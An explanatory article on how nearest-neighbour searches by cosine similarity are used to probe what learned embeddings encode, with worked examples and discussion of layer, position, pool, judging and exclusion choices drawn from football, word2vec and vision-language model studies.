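# Nearest-neighbour retrieval by cosine similarity as a test of what learned embeddings encode

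## What a nearest-neighbour check does

An embedding is a vector, an ordered list of numbers, that a trained model assigns to an item such as a word, an image, a sentence or a football player. The individual numbers rarely mean anything to a human reader, so people who want to know what a model has learned about an item usually compare whole vectors. They pick one item, the query, measure how closely its vector lines up with the vector of every item in some set, the pool, and list the few that line up best. *A Universal Dense Football Event Representation Based on TabTransformer* (2026) contains a typical example. It uses a model to turn football events into vectors, then averages these over a season to get one vector per player. To help clubs find replacements, it lists the five closest matches for each of several elite players. In every case the top matches play the same position as the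 query player.

That looks like evidence that the model has learned something about football. How strong this evidence is depends on which vectors went into the search, how closeness was measured, and what claim the list is used to support.

### Table entries, hidden states and unembeddings

A single network usually contains several vectors for the same item. *Modeling Matches as Language* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an example, ScoutGPT, which models football matches. It is built like a small language model and reads a match as a sequence of tokens, which are discrete symbols, each numbered with an integer. Each on-ball event is ten tokens: team, role, player, type of action, two start and two end coordinates, elapsed time, and outcome. A table holds one vector for each distinct token as a row of numbers, so every player has a row.

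Before training, such rows normally hold random numbers. During training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and an optimiser then adjusts all the numbers involved slightly to make the actual next token more probable. After many rounds, a player's row holds whatever helped to predict the play around that player. The row's contents therefore depend on what the model is trained to predict. Hong and colleagues left the player's identity out of the prediction targets because including it made the player vectors reflect team more than playing style.

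A table row stays fixed once training ends, but a hidden state is a vector that the network computes for each input, at a particular layer and position. ScoutGPT adds a position vector to each row and passes the sums through a stack of layers, where each position takes in information from earlier positions. A midfielder therefore has one row in the table but a different hidden state in every passage of play.

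At the output end stands another set of vectors, the unembeddings, one for each possible answer. The model multiplies the final hidden state with each unembedding to get a score for that answer, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)), or for short p(y|x) ∝ exp(f(x)·g(y)).

In this formula, x is the input, f(x) is the final hidden state, g(y) is the unembedding of answer y, and the sum runs over all possible answers y′. The dot is the dot product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Three answers with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

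The formula also applies well outside football. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) uses it for a family of models that includes language models and several kinds of image classifier. *Compositional Structures in Neural Embedding and Interaction Decompositions* (2024) also applies it to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, where f encodes the picture and g the caption. Terminology varies. *All or None* (2024), for example, uses "embedding" only for f(x), whereas people who run neighbour checks also use it for table rows.

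In this formula an f always meets a g. Nothing in it multiplies the rows of two players, or two hidden states, with each other. A neighbour check on such a model thus measures a relation that training never scored directly, and if the neighbours make sense, that is a by-product which needs an explanation. (Many sentence-embedding models are an exception, since their training does compare two outputs of the same network.)

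### Measuring closeness

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|).

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The vectors' lengths don't affect it. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) break the search into three steps: score every reference vector against the query's vector, keep the k highest scores, and return the items they belong to, which are the k nearest neighbours. If the query is in the reference pool, it has to be removed first, because its cosine with itself is 1.

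For example, a query q = (3, 4) has length 5, and the pool contains three vectors, a = (4, 3), b = (1, 2) and c = (12, 5). For a, the dot product is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, and dividing by 5×5 gives a cosine of 0.96. For b, the dot product is 11, and dividing by 5×2.236 gives 0.984. For c, it is 56, and dividing by 5×13 gives 0.862. The ranking by cosine is b, a, c, so with k = 2 the list would contain b and a.

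| Pool vector | Length | Dot product with q | Cosine with q | Squared distance, all vectors scaled to length 1 | Squared distance, unscaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = (4, 3) | 5 | 24 | 0.960 | 0.080 | 2 |
| b = (1, 2) | 2.24 | 11 | 0.984 | 0.032 | 8 |
| c = (12, 5) | 13 | 56 | 0.862 | 0.277 | 82 |

Euclidean distance ranks neighbours in the same order as cosine similarity when all vectors have length 1. The squared distance between u and v is u·u + v·v − 2u·v. For unit vectors, the first two terms are each 1 and u·v is the cosine, so the squared distance is 2 − 2cos(u, v), which falls as the cosine rises. Software that searches only by Euclidean distance will therefore return the cosine neighbours if the user scales the vectors to length 1 first.

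Without scaling, the measures no longer agree. The raw dot product ranks c first, then a, then b, the reverse of the cosine ranking, because c is long. Unscaled distance gives a third ranking, with a first, then b, then c. The example exaggerates how much the measures differ. Opitz, Möller and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* that dot product and cosine correlate strongly in practice for text embeddings. But length can carry information that cosine discards. In the softmax formula, a longer unembedding raises the score of its answer whenever it points roughly the same way as the hidden state.

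### Why neighbours carry information at all

The classic case is word2vec, a program for learning word vectors that Google released in 2013. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) introduced its two training schemes. One of them, skip-gram, predicts the words that surround a given word in a text. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues, 2013) writes this prediction with the softmax formula. Each word has an input vector v, which serves as f(x), and an output vector v′, which serves as g(y). There are no layers in between, so f(x) is a row of a table.

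Suppose every surrounding word, such as "cup" or "hot", is equally likely near "tea" and near "coffee". By the softmax formula, the log of the ratio between the probabilities of two surrounding words c and d, given a word w, is v_w·(v′_c − v′_d), because the denominator cancels. If the model has learned these probabilities correctly, the ratios are the same for tea and coffee, so (v_tea − v_coffee)·(v′_c − v′_d) = 0 for every pair c and d. If the differences between output vectors also span the whole space, v_tea − v_coffee must be zero, so tea and coffee have the same vector even if no sentence mentions both.

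Real words share only some of their contexts, so for them the argument gives a tendency, not a proof. In *word2vec Explained*, Goldberg and Levy (2014) argued informally that words with many shared contexts end up similar, and called their own explanation "very hand-wavy". They soon found a firmer result, which *Word Embedding Algorithms as Generalized Low Rank Models and their Canonical Form* (2019) recounts. It concerns negative sampling, which trains word2vec with less computation by having the model learn to tell real word pairs from random ones instead of computing a sum over the whole vocabulary. If the vectors have enough dimensions, this training reaches its optimum when the dot product of a word's vector and a context word's vector equals their pointwise mutual information minus a constant. Pointwise mutual information, log[P(x, y) / (P(x)P(y))], measures how much more often two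 words occur together than they would by chance, so the vectors in effect compress a table of co-occurrence counts.

In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) proved that the word vectors of the months form a circle because how often two months occur together depends, to a good approximation, only on the interval between them. With a moderate number of dimensions, the circle survived even after they removed every sentence in which two months occur together. They attribute this to the many other words whose use varies with the time of year, so that a month's place in the calendar can be recovered from how often it occurs with those words alone. The predicted shapes also match the hidden states of large language models.

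A word's neighbours reflect its relations with the whole vocabulary, so they are hard to dismiss as an accident of a few sentences. But counts of which words occur near which are enough to produce a sensible list of neighbours, so such a list is weak evidence for any more elaborate ability.

The word2vec papers show how casually people used neighbour lists. In the first, Mikolov and colleagues remarked that earlier work typically printed a table of example words with their most similar words and left readers to "understand them intuitively". Because it is easy to show that "France" is close to "Italy", they built a harder test of 8,869 semantic and 10,675 syntactic analogy questions, such as which word relates to "small" as "biggest" relates to "big". The second paper still prints a neighbour table, for five infrequent words. An older model's neighbours for "graffiti" were "cheesecake", "gossip"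 and "dioramas", while the new model's were "spray paint", the misspelling "grafitti" and "taggers". The contrast is striking, but five words are very few. Mikolov and colleagues had also trained the new model on about 30 billion words, two to three orders of magnitude more than was typical in earlier work, so the table cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method and how much from the extra text.

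### How the check differs from a linear probe

The usual alternative is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property from a model's vectors. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a probe to each layer of image networks. Each probe computes softmax(Wh + b) from the layer's hidden state h, and training it changes only W and b, leaving the network fixed.

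A probe has to be trained on labelled examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) explains that a probe's accuracy depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the model under study, and that a flexible probe may memorise which label goes with which word. A nearest-neighbour search involves no training and needs no labels to produce its list, though scoring the list may require them. Krojer and colleagues describe searches over a model's own input or output embedding table as an unsupervised version of linear probing, with the existing table in place of the learned matrix W.

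A nearest-neighbour check can miss a property that the vector encodes, because cosine similarity compares whole vectors at once. Suppose each player's embedding is a unit vector, and the group of entries that records preferred foot makes up 4% of its squared length. The cosine of two players is the sum of the contributions from all groups of entries, and this group can contribute only between −0.04 and 0.04. Differences in the other 96% will easily outweigh that. A probe could put all its weight on this small group and identify the preferred foot without error, even if the neighbour lists showed no sign of it.

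Neighbours that seem close because of one property may be close because of another. Opitz and colleagues point out that a single similarity score for two texts can mix similar meaning, related topics, paraphrase and shared words. They illustrate this with a model that splits the score into aspects, whereas an ordinary embedding model returns only the total. "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" score 0.76 overall, with the shared concepts raising the score and the different numbers lowering it.

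### Four claims that people draw from a list

People use neighbour lists to support at least four claims, each of which needs more evidence than the one before it: that the items lie close together, that their vectors encode a property, that the model uses the property, and that the pattern holds for new data.

The search computes how close the items are for the given vectors, pool and measure, but even this result needs checking. *A Universal Dense Football Event Representation Based on TabTransformer* reports many similarities of 1.0 and attributes them to averaging over a season, which removes most of the variation between players in the same position. When the printed scores tie, the order of the five names may depend on decimals that aren't shown.

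To claim that the vectors encode a property such as position, one has to show that, over many queries, players in the same position appear together more often than they would by chance. One also has to rule out distortions such as hubs, which are items that appear in far more lists than expected, and properties that correlate with position. Centre-backs, for example, touch the ball in similar parts of the pitch, so vectors that recorded only the location of touches could produce much the same lists. The football paper presents its search as a way to find players of similar style, and agreement on position is weak evidence for that claim.

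Static vectors cannot show whether the model uses the property, because that is a question about cause and effect. Belinkov reports an experiment, run with Ravichander and Hovy, in which every training example had the same value of some linguistic property, so the property could not help the model with its task. A probe could still learn to predict it from the model's vectors. Evidence of use has to come from changing the internal vector and observing how the output changes. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a language model that refuses some requests. If the hidden states at one layer predict refusal, then refusal is decodable from that layer. To support the claim that those states influence refusal, researchers have to replace them and find that the refusal rate changes.

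The result of an intervention is evidence only about the conditions under which someone tried it. Joshi and colleagues add that, in the refusal example, a successful intervention does not show that the effect extends to new ways of tricking the model into compliance. They cite work in which parts of a network that seemed to account for a behaviour on one test set proved unreliable once the inputs changed. A claim that the footballer pattern extends to new data therefore needs a test on another season or league, with vectors and labels that were not used to find the pattern.

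## Choosing the vectors and the pool to search

A nearest-neighbour search can return only items in its pool. If the query is a photograph of a heron and the pool contains only kitchen utensils, a search for five neighbours returns five ranked utensils, and the output doesn't show that the pool had no birds. A poor query vector is just as hard to spot, because the search returns a full list even when the vector holds almost no information about the item. The choice of vectors and pool therefore deserves as much scrutiny as the neighbours.

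Much of the recent evidence on these choices comes from vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. A vision encoder divides the picture into small square patches and computes a vector for each. A small network, the projector, converts each vector into a visual token, which is a vector of the size the language model takes as input. The language model then processes the visual tokens layer by layer, alongside the text. A visual token doesn't correspond to a particular word, so researchers try to find out what it encodes by looking for words or texts with similar vectors.

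### Which layer

Early layers of a language model mainly represent the item itself, middle layers mix in its context, and the last layers prepare the next output. Vectors from the early or middle layers are therefore usually the right ones for checking what an item means, and vectors from near the end for checking what the model is about to produce.

The last layer can be misleading in speech models. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, studied models trained on sequences that alternate between written text and speech converted into discrete sound units. At each layer, they measured how much probability the hidden states assigned to text tokens and to speech tokens. In one model, speech tokens dominated up to about layer 2, text tokens from there to about layer 25, and speech tokens again in the last three layers. The written form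 of the spoken word was easiest to recover in the middle layers. Someone who searched for text neighbours only at the last layer could have concluded that the model never represents speech as words.

A layer that is too late for the question being studied can also produce neighbours that make sense but are evidence about something else. Krojer and colleagues describe a picture containing the written word "couch". Comparing the visual token with hidden states of text gave "couch", but comparing it with the unembeddings gave "potato", a plausible next word.

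No single layer is best for everything. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, gave the language model Qwen3-14B the captions of 1,024 pictures and asked it to imagine each scene. They then tested whether captions with similar vectors belonged to pictures that a separate image model also placed close together. For hidden states at the prompt's tokens, intermediate layers agreed best with the image model. For hidden states at the tokens the model generated in reply, late layers did well. The paper does not explain this difference. Averaging across layers roughly matched the best single layer but did not beat it.

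The safest course is to run the check at several layers and report the results for all of them. Anyone who reports only one layer should choose it using one set of queries and report results on a different set, because with thirty layers to pick from, one may look good by chance.

### Which position

Most items cover several positions. A rare word may span three tokens, a spoken word a dozen sound units, and a dog in a photograph forty patches. In most language models, the hidden state at "New" in "New York" cannot reflect "York" because "York" comes later. This is a reason to use the vector at the item's last position.

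For speech, the last position isn't reliable either. Sternberg and colleagues found that the written word could typically be recovered at only a few of a spoken word's positions, and that these varied from word to word. They therefore counted a word as recovered if it appeared among the top candidates at any of its positions. This rule catches signals that a fixed position would miss, but it also makes chance matches more likely. To measure how much chance contributed, they applied the same procedure to other words of similar frequency, which scored much lower.

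Some positions hold no information about the item. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, estimate that about 40% of the visual tokens entering a language model are independent of the picture. In one group of these tokens, the average vectors for different pictures had cosines above 0.99 with each other. That group's nearest entry in the input embedding table was "igh", and another group's was "jav". Removing both groups left the model's average benchmark score practically unchanged, at 52.8 against 52.7. Many other tokens had punctuation marks or partial syllables as neighbours.

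Searches at a bad position tend to return the same meaningless neighbours for every query. Krojer and colleagues similarly noticed early in their work that the visual tokens they could not interpret often shared neighbours and often came from the background. A quick test is to run the search at the same position for a handful of unrelated items; the position is unsuitable if the lists of neighbours barely change.

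One can also get around the problem by restricting which patches are sampled. Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, drew one patch per picture from the central 60% of the grid to avoid background and padding. This is sensible, but the resulting percentages describe central patches, not visual tokens in general.

### Whether to average over positions

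Averaging combines many vectors into one, which suits claims about a whole player, scene or text. Whether it helps depends on what the separate vectors contain. Wang and colleagues found that the average over 128 generated tokens agreed better with the pictures than any single generated token did, scoring 0.410 on their measure of agreement. The average over prompt tokens scored 0.184, about as good as the best single tokens near the end of the prompt. The vectors for early prompt tokens are computed without the tokens that follow, so including them can dilute the average.

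Averaging might also have raised the measure simply by reducing noise. To test this, Wang and colleagues compared the average with noisy copies of itself. The average did better than the copies when each caption was paired with its own picture, but this advantage disappeared when they shuffled the pictures.

Errors anywhere in a text also affect the average of its token vectors. When Qwen3-14B processed text that a weaker model had generated, agreement with the pictures rose and then fell as the average included more tokens. Wang and colleagues suspect that the later text conflicted with what Qwen3-14B had learned. In one case, the weaker model placed Dublin's Poolbeg power station in Ontario.

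Vector length affects the average, even though the later cosine comparison ignores it. The plain average of (1, 0) and (0, 10) is (0.5, 5), which has a cosine of 0.995 with the long vector and only 0.10 with the short one. If both are first scaled to length 1, the average has a cosine of 0.71 with each. This matters in practice because Krojer and colleagues found visual tokens with lengths above 100,000 in some models. Scaling first gives every position equal weight, and leaving the lengths alone makes sense only if longer vectors should count more.

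Too much averaging makes vectors hard to tell apart. In the football study from the previous section, for example, the season averages had many similarities of 1.0. Comparing the averaged vector's neighbours with those of a few of the vectors that went into it can reveal this problem. If the individual vectors have sensible, varied neighbours and the average has bland ones, averaging has removed the information the check was meant to find.

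### Three pools for the same visual tokens

Krojer and colleagues searched three pools with the same visual tokens. EmbeddingLens, their name for an older approach, searches the input embedding table by cosine similarity. The argument for this pool is that the projector has to produce vectors that fit the language model's input. LogitLens searches the unembeddings by dot product, which in effect computes what the model would output if the layer in question were its last. These two pools are limited to the model's vocabulary, which includes word fragments and pieces of program code, and hold one fixed vector per entry.

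LatentLens, a new method from Krojer and colleagues, fills the pool with hidden states. They passed 2.99 million captions through the language model. The captions come from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs in which people have described individual regions. They stored the hidden states of the captions' tokens at eight layers, keeping at most 20 contexts for each token in the vocabulary. Each neighbour is therefore a word in a particular caption, such as "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks".

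| Method | What the pool contains | Score | Visual tokens judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbeddingLens | Input embedding table | Cosine | 32% |
| LogitLens | Unembeddings | Dot product | 24% |
| LatentLens | Hidden states of caption words | Cosine | 68% |

The percentages are averages over 15 vision-language models and all the layers tested. Nine of the models combine one of three language models with one of three vision encoders. For these, Krojer and colleagues trained only the projector, using picture captions, and tested 100 patches from 100 pictures at nine layers of each model. The other six models are ready-made.

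The averages combine very different results from different models. With EmbeddingLens, 34–62% of visual tokens were interpretable in the models built on the language model OLMo-7B, but less than 20% were in those built on Qwen2-7B. In the ready-made Molmo-72B, the share was 70%, not far below the 78% with LatentLens. With LatentLens, only 33–35% of visual tokens were interpretable in two ready-made models with more than 30 billion parameters.

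Earlier work had suggested that visual tokens rarely have meaningful neighbours, and the table shows how much that finding depended on the pool. It does not show why the caption pool did better, because that pool differs from the other two in both its content and the source of its vectors. Its entries come from descriptions of photographs, and its vectors are hidden states from inside the network.

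There is good evidence that it matters where the vectors come from. Visual tokens at the input were often closest to text from the middle layers. With OLMo-7B and one of the encoders, most neighbours of input-level visual tokens came from layer 8. With Qwen2-7B and the same encoder, the closest text came from layer 16 whichever layer the visual token came from. Krojer and colleagues call this the Mid-Layer Leap, and it also appeared in all six ready-made models. They attribute it to visual tokens arriving already rich in context and then changing little. In their own models, visual tokens often kept a cosine above 0.8 with their input vectors into the middle layers, while text tokens often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. A pool restricted to the query's own layer would have missed these matches, so a pool of hidden states should cover several layers.

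A vocabulary pool can also work well if the query is first converted to a suitable form. Feucht and colleagues identified the attention heads that a vision-language model needs to read words in pictures. (Attention heads carry information from one position to another.) They combined the weights of these heads into one matrix, multiplied each visual token by it, and scored the result against the unembeddings. This gave sensible words from layer 0 onwards, where plain LogitLens gives mostly noise. In three of four models, the method performed about as well as LatentLens under the same judging procedure. In the fourth, Llava-Next-34B, where LatentLens did poorly in the early and middle layers, the method scored 40.5 points higher on average. The vocabulary therefore contained suitable words, and much of LogitLens's failure in early layers came from comparing vectors that were not in comparable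 form.

Not every transformation helps. Krojer and colleagues also tried Tuned Lens, which trains a small correction for each layer so that its output resembles the model's final prediction. Across four models, its results ranged from 1.8 points above LogitLens to 9.1 points below. The correction brings out the next word, which may not describe the patch.

Which pool works better can depend on the test material, so a comparison on one kind of data is a weak basis for recommending a pool in general. Sternberg and colleagues built a text pool for speech models by averaging each word's hidden states over many sentences. On short synthetic prompts, such as "The capital of France is", the correct word was among the top ten for 68% of spoken words in one model with the text pool, against 62% with the unembeddings. On natural recordings, the unembeddings did better, with 72% against 40% for the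 text pool.

### What a pool leaves out

Pool size mattered less than one might expect. Krojer and colleagues repeated the test with random samples of their full pool, on three models at four layers. With the full pool, 71.6% of visual tokens were interpretable, compared with 72.5% for a 10% sample, 67.3% for a 1% sample and 58.4% for a 0.1% sample. They suggest that a smaller pool makes the descriptions less precise without changing whether a token is interpretable. The results are consistent with this, but they also show that the measure is coarse, since removing 99% of the descriptions lowered the share of interpretable tokens by only 4.3 percentage points.

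Krojer and colleagues tested more directly whether better descriptions existed outside the pool. For 20 visual tokens, they had the language model GPT-4o write variations on the closest captions, kept the variations with the highest cosine, and repeated this for six rounds. In 17 cases they found a closer text than any in the pool. One visual token's best match had been "a white and black peaked building with a peaked roof", with a cosine of 0.415, and "grand arched beige building" reached 0.463. For another, "the placard shows assorted meats" replaced "the sign reads dried beef king". The top neighbour is only the closest text in the pool, so details such as the colours or the beef may appear only because of which texts the pool happened to contain.

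The pool's contents also affect the overall results. Nouns made up 45–50% of the LatentLens neighbours, and Krojer and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect Visual Genome, whose captions mostly name objects. They expect weaker results for specialised scientific images, which the captions hardly cover; the search would still return five everyday phrases for an X-ray, for example.

If the pool lacks the query's category, the top cosine is often well below that of other queries, but not always, because some vectors have high cosines with almost everything. A better test is to add known answers to the pool. Testing whether a model distinguishes herons from storks requires a pool with several of each, along with plausible wrong answers such as cranes and flamingos. If the pool contains only herons and lorries, a list full of herons is little evidence that the model can tell herons from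 similar birds.

### What counted as interpretable

The 68% also depends on what the judge, GPT-5, accepted. Krojer and colleagues gave it the picture with a red box around the patch and its eight surrounding patches, plus the five nearest words. They left out the sentences around the words because GPT-5 tended to find far-fetched connections in them. A visual token counted as interpretable if at least one of the five words named something visible in the box, described a related idea such as a mood or activity, or named something elsewhere in the picture.

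To check the judge, the researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.68, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that random labelling with the same frequencies would have produced about 51% agreement. GPT-5 therefore applies the rule much as people do, but since both used the same generous rule, their agreement doesn't show that the rule is good.

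Depending on the model and layer, roughly 65–75% of the related words named something visible in the box. The rest were abstract or referred to other parts of the picture, and words for other parts are poor evidence about what this patch encodes.

The paper reports no control in which the judge scores randomly drawn descriptions. A visual token passes if any one of its five words is judged related to the picture, so some tokens could pass by chance. If a random caption word had a 5% probability of being judged related to a random picture, and the five words were independent, 23% of visual tokens would pass. At 10% it would be 41%, and at 20% it would be 67%. Words such as "white", "background" and "wall" fit many photographs.

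Two of the paper's experiments give a rough idea of the floor. After only 100 training steps, 11.7% of visual tokens counted as interpretable under LatentLens, compared with 71.3% at the end of training. This is encouragingly low, although the neighbours found with a barely trained projector are not a random sample of the pool. In the other experiment, the model learned only to answer "top" or "bottom" when asked where an object was. Its visual tokens shared no top-five neighbours with those of the captioning model, yet about 38% of them still counted as interpretable because of a few generic words such as "upper", "background" and "outside".

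The rise from 11.7% to 71.3% is solid evidence that training on captions brings visual tokens close to related text, because the pool and the judge stayed the same throughout. The gap between 68% and 32% is harder to interpret. The caption pool probably has the higher chance rate, because its entries are words that people used to describe photographs, while an entry from the vocabulary may be a scrap of code. How much of the gap this explains is unknown, but giving the judge the same lists of words with the wrong pictures would show it. The replication by Feucht and colleagues used the same judge and the same rule, so it doesn't resolve this uncertainty.

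Sternberg and colleagues avoided the difficulty by using items that have one correct answer. A spoken word has one written form, so no one has to judge what counts as related, and distractor words provide a chance baseline. This design is better when the material allows it.

### Which items to exclude

Some items resemble the query for reasons unrelated to the claim being tested, and they can fill the list of nearest neighbours. Video is the clearest example. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input*, trained a model on 221 hours of video from a camera worn on one child's head between the ages of 6 and 32 months, together with transcripts of what adults said to the child. They wanted to see whether the model's vectors group recurring scenes of a child's life.

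The video has five frames per second. If the search ranked single frames, the five closest in time to a query would all lie within 0.6 seconds of it and look almost the same. They would fill a list of five even if the search compared raw pixel values. Jiang and colleagues instead divided the video into segments of roughly three minutes and averaged the vectors of sampled frames within each. This does not remove the problem, because an hour-long recording would contain about 20 such segments, many with the same room, light and clothes. The other 19 segments from the query's recording would make up only 0.4% of the roughly 4,400 segments, but they could fill the list nearly four times.

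Jiang and colleagues therefore barred every segment from the query's own recording. The remaining neighbours still made sense. Patios with play mats matched other patios with play mats, and picture-book scenes and kitchens also found their counterparts. The paper presents this as a light qualitative check and gives a few example queries but no success rate. Even with this rule, a model could pass by recognising a particular kitchen rather than by learning what kitchens have in common, because all the video comes from one child and two recordings may well show the same room. Distinguishing these explanations would require barring segments from the same room or searching another child's recordings.

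The same reasoning applies to passages from one document, photographs from one camera session and copies of one web page. The exclusion has to cover everything from the shared source, because excluding only exact duplicates leaves the near-duplicates in. A check on role also has to exclude other vectors of the same item, or a player's best match may be that player in another season. Too broad a rule may remove genuine neighbours. Printing the list with and without the exclusion shows how much it changes the results.

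The same caption can appear more than once in the results even after duplicates are removed from the corpus. Krojer and colleagues removed repeated captions, but each remaining caption contributes vectors for several words at several layers. In one of their randomly chosen examples, the caption "controls are on the center console" ranks both first and third. Keeping only the best match per caption would have made room for a different caption.

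Other exclusions remove entries that have no content. When Feucht and colleagues rebuilt the LatentLens pool, they found blank-space tokens among the nearest neighbours, mostly in the middle layers of one model. They retrieved 32 neighbours and kept the first five that were not blank. Retrieving extra neighbours and then filtering them is good practice if the rule is fixed in advance. Deleting neighbours because they look like nonsense would remove the evidence that a check might fail.

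### How many neighbours

A small k limits the test to the closest matches, but it makes the result sensitive to tiny differences in cosine. A large k gives steadier results and may reveal a second group of neighbours that doesn't appear in the first few places. It also makes lenient criteria easier to meet, because one good match is easier to find among ten neighbours than among five. Sternberg and colleagues report results for both k = 1 and k = 10, so readers can see how often the correct word came first and how often it was among the ten nearest.

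The pool limits how large k can usefully be. If the query is "March" and the pool contains the other eleven months, a list of 20 must include at least nine words that are not months, which can make even a good embedding look poor. So k should stay below the number of relevant items left after exclusions. If a conclusion holds at k = 5 but fails at k = 10, it is trustworthy only if a shortage of relevant items explains the failure.

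### Exact or approximate search

An exact search over 500,000 vectors of 4,096 numbers each takes about two billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor completes in a fraction of a second. Krojer and colleagues report about 29 milliseconds of search time per picture once the pool is in memory. Building the pool took about 13 hours for each language model, and storing it took about 26 gigabytes.

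Approximate methods save time on much larger pools. Many of them sort the pool into clusters beforehand and search only the clusters closest to the query, so they miss any true neighbour in a cluster they skip. These misses are not visible in the printed list, because the next-best items fill the gaps. To estimate how many neighbours are missed, one can run an exact search for a few hundred queries and count how many of the exact neighbours the approximate search also returned. Storing vectors with fewer digits, as Krojer and colleagues did to save space, can also swap neighbours whose cosines are nearly equal.

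Exact search is practical for most checks. If memory is short, a random sample of the pool is often better than an approximate index, because sampling removes every kind of item at about the same rate, whereas an approximate index may lose more neighbours for some queries than for others. The 1% sample of the LatentLens pool needed only about 250 megabytes.

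## Telling identity, role and context apart

For the word "walk" in "We went for a long walk by the river", the identity is the word itself, the role is noun, and the context is the rest of the sentence. In football, the identity might be Bukayo Saka, the role right winger, and the context Arsenal's 2023/24 season, including his team-mates and opponents. In a photograph of a chipped blue mug full of pens, the identity is that mug, the role is pen holder, and the context is the desk and the light from the window.

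A single vector can encode an item's identity, role and context, and cosine similarity combines all three into one number. If the query is a picture of a mug holding brushes on a desk, another picture of the same mug may be close to it because of identity, a jam jar full of brushes because of role, and a stapler on the same desk because of context. The list of neighbours doesn't show which property made each one rank highly. What counts as identity also depends on the question. In a study of clubs, the club is the item and its players are part of the context.

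### When the parts add up

A simple model makes the mixing exact. Suppose every vector is a sum of three parts,

v = √0.6·i + √0.3·r + √0.1·c,

where i, r and c are vectors of length 1 for identity, role and context. The three parts lie in separate directions at right angles to each other. Different identities also have vectors at right angles, and so do different roles and different contexts. Then v has length 1, and the cosine of two items is the sum of the squared weights of whatever they share.

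| What two items share | Cosine |
|---|---|
| Identity, role and context | 1.0 |
| Identity and role | 0.9 |
| Identity and context | 0.7 |
| Identity only | 0.6 |
| Role and context | 0.4 |
| Role only | 0.3 |
| Context only | 0.1 |
| Nothing | 0 |

An item that shares only the query's identity scores 0.6, and one that shares its role and context but not its identity scores 0.4. So every item with the query's identity ranks above every item without it.

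A pool of 400 hidden states could be made from 40 words, each used once as a noun and once as a verb on each of five topics. If the query is "walk" as a noun, its nine nearest neighbours are the nine other uses of "walk". Role makes up 30% of the squared length, but someone who sees only the words in the list might conclude that the vectors encode nothing but the word. If the other uses of "walk" are removed from the pool, the 39 nearest neighbours are other nouns on the same topic, with a cosine of 0.4. The next 156 are nouns on other topics, with a cosine of 0.3, and verbs appear only from place 196 onwards.

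The earlier scores already showed some effect of role, with the four other noun uses of "walk" at 0.9 and the five verb uses at 0.7 or 0.6. But this comparison is possible only for items that occur in more than one role. If a goalkeeper has never played in another position, all his vectors are goalkeeper vectors, and the effect of role can't be seen until his own vectors are removed from the pool.

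### How far real vectors fit

Research on image models partly supports the additive model. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) argue in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a model can recognise familiar concepts in new combinations only if its vectors split into a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. They found that three families of image models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, partly have this structure, and that more of it correlated with better performance on unseen combinations.

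For language, Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, measured the parts in six models with 125 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They chose 78 English word forms that occur as both nouns and verbs, averaged each word's hidden states separately for the two classes, and split every average M into four terms:

M(word, class) = μ + α(word) + β(class) + γ(word, class).

Here μ is the overall mean, α is what a word's noun and verb uses have in common, and β is what all nouns or all verbs have in common. The interaction term γ is whatever "walk" as a verb has beyond what it shares with "walk" as a noun and with other verbs. In a purely additive model, γ would be zero.

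At the last layer, the word accounted for 19–36% of the variation between hidden states, the class for 1.5–3% and the interaction for 3–8%. The remaining 56–72% was specific to the context of each occurrence. The weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 are therefore a teaching example. In these models, context is the largest part and role is by far the smallest.

The figures for one model, Pythia-1.4B, give an idea of what a neighbour search would find there: 18.8% for the word, 2.4% for the class and 6.8% for the interaction. With only two classes, β and γ point in opposite directions for a word's noun and verb uses, so they count positively when the class matches and negatively when it doesn't. After subtracting the overall mean, and for occurrences whose contexts have nothing in common, the expected cosines are roughly these:

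| Pair of occurrences | Sum | Expected cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Same word, same class | 0.188 + 0.024 + 0.068 | 0.28 |
| Same word, other class | 0.188 − 0.024 − 0.068 | 0.10 |
| Other word, same class | 0.024 | 0.02 |
| Other word, other class | −0.024 | −0.02 |

Being a noun makes a large difference among the uses of one word, and hardly any among different words. With all uses of "walk" excluded, nouns would lead verbs by only about 0.05 on average, and any resemblance between contexts could easily outweigh that. A search confined to uses of "walk" would separate the classes far better, but most of the gap would come from the interaction, which is particular to each word. It would be poor evidence that the model has a general notion of a noun. (The estimate is rough for another reason too: Houghton and colleagues first divided each vector entry by its standard deviation, so cosines of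 the raw vectors may differ.)

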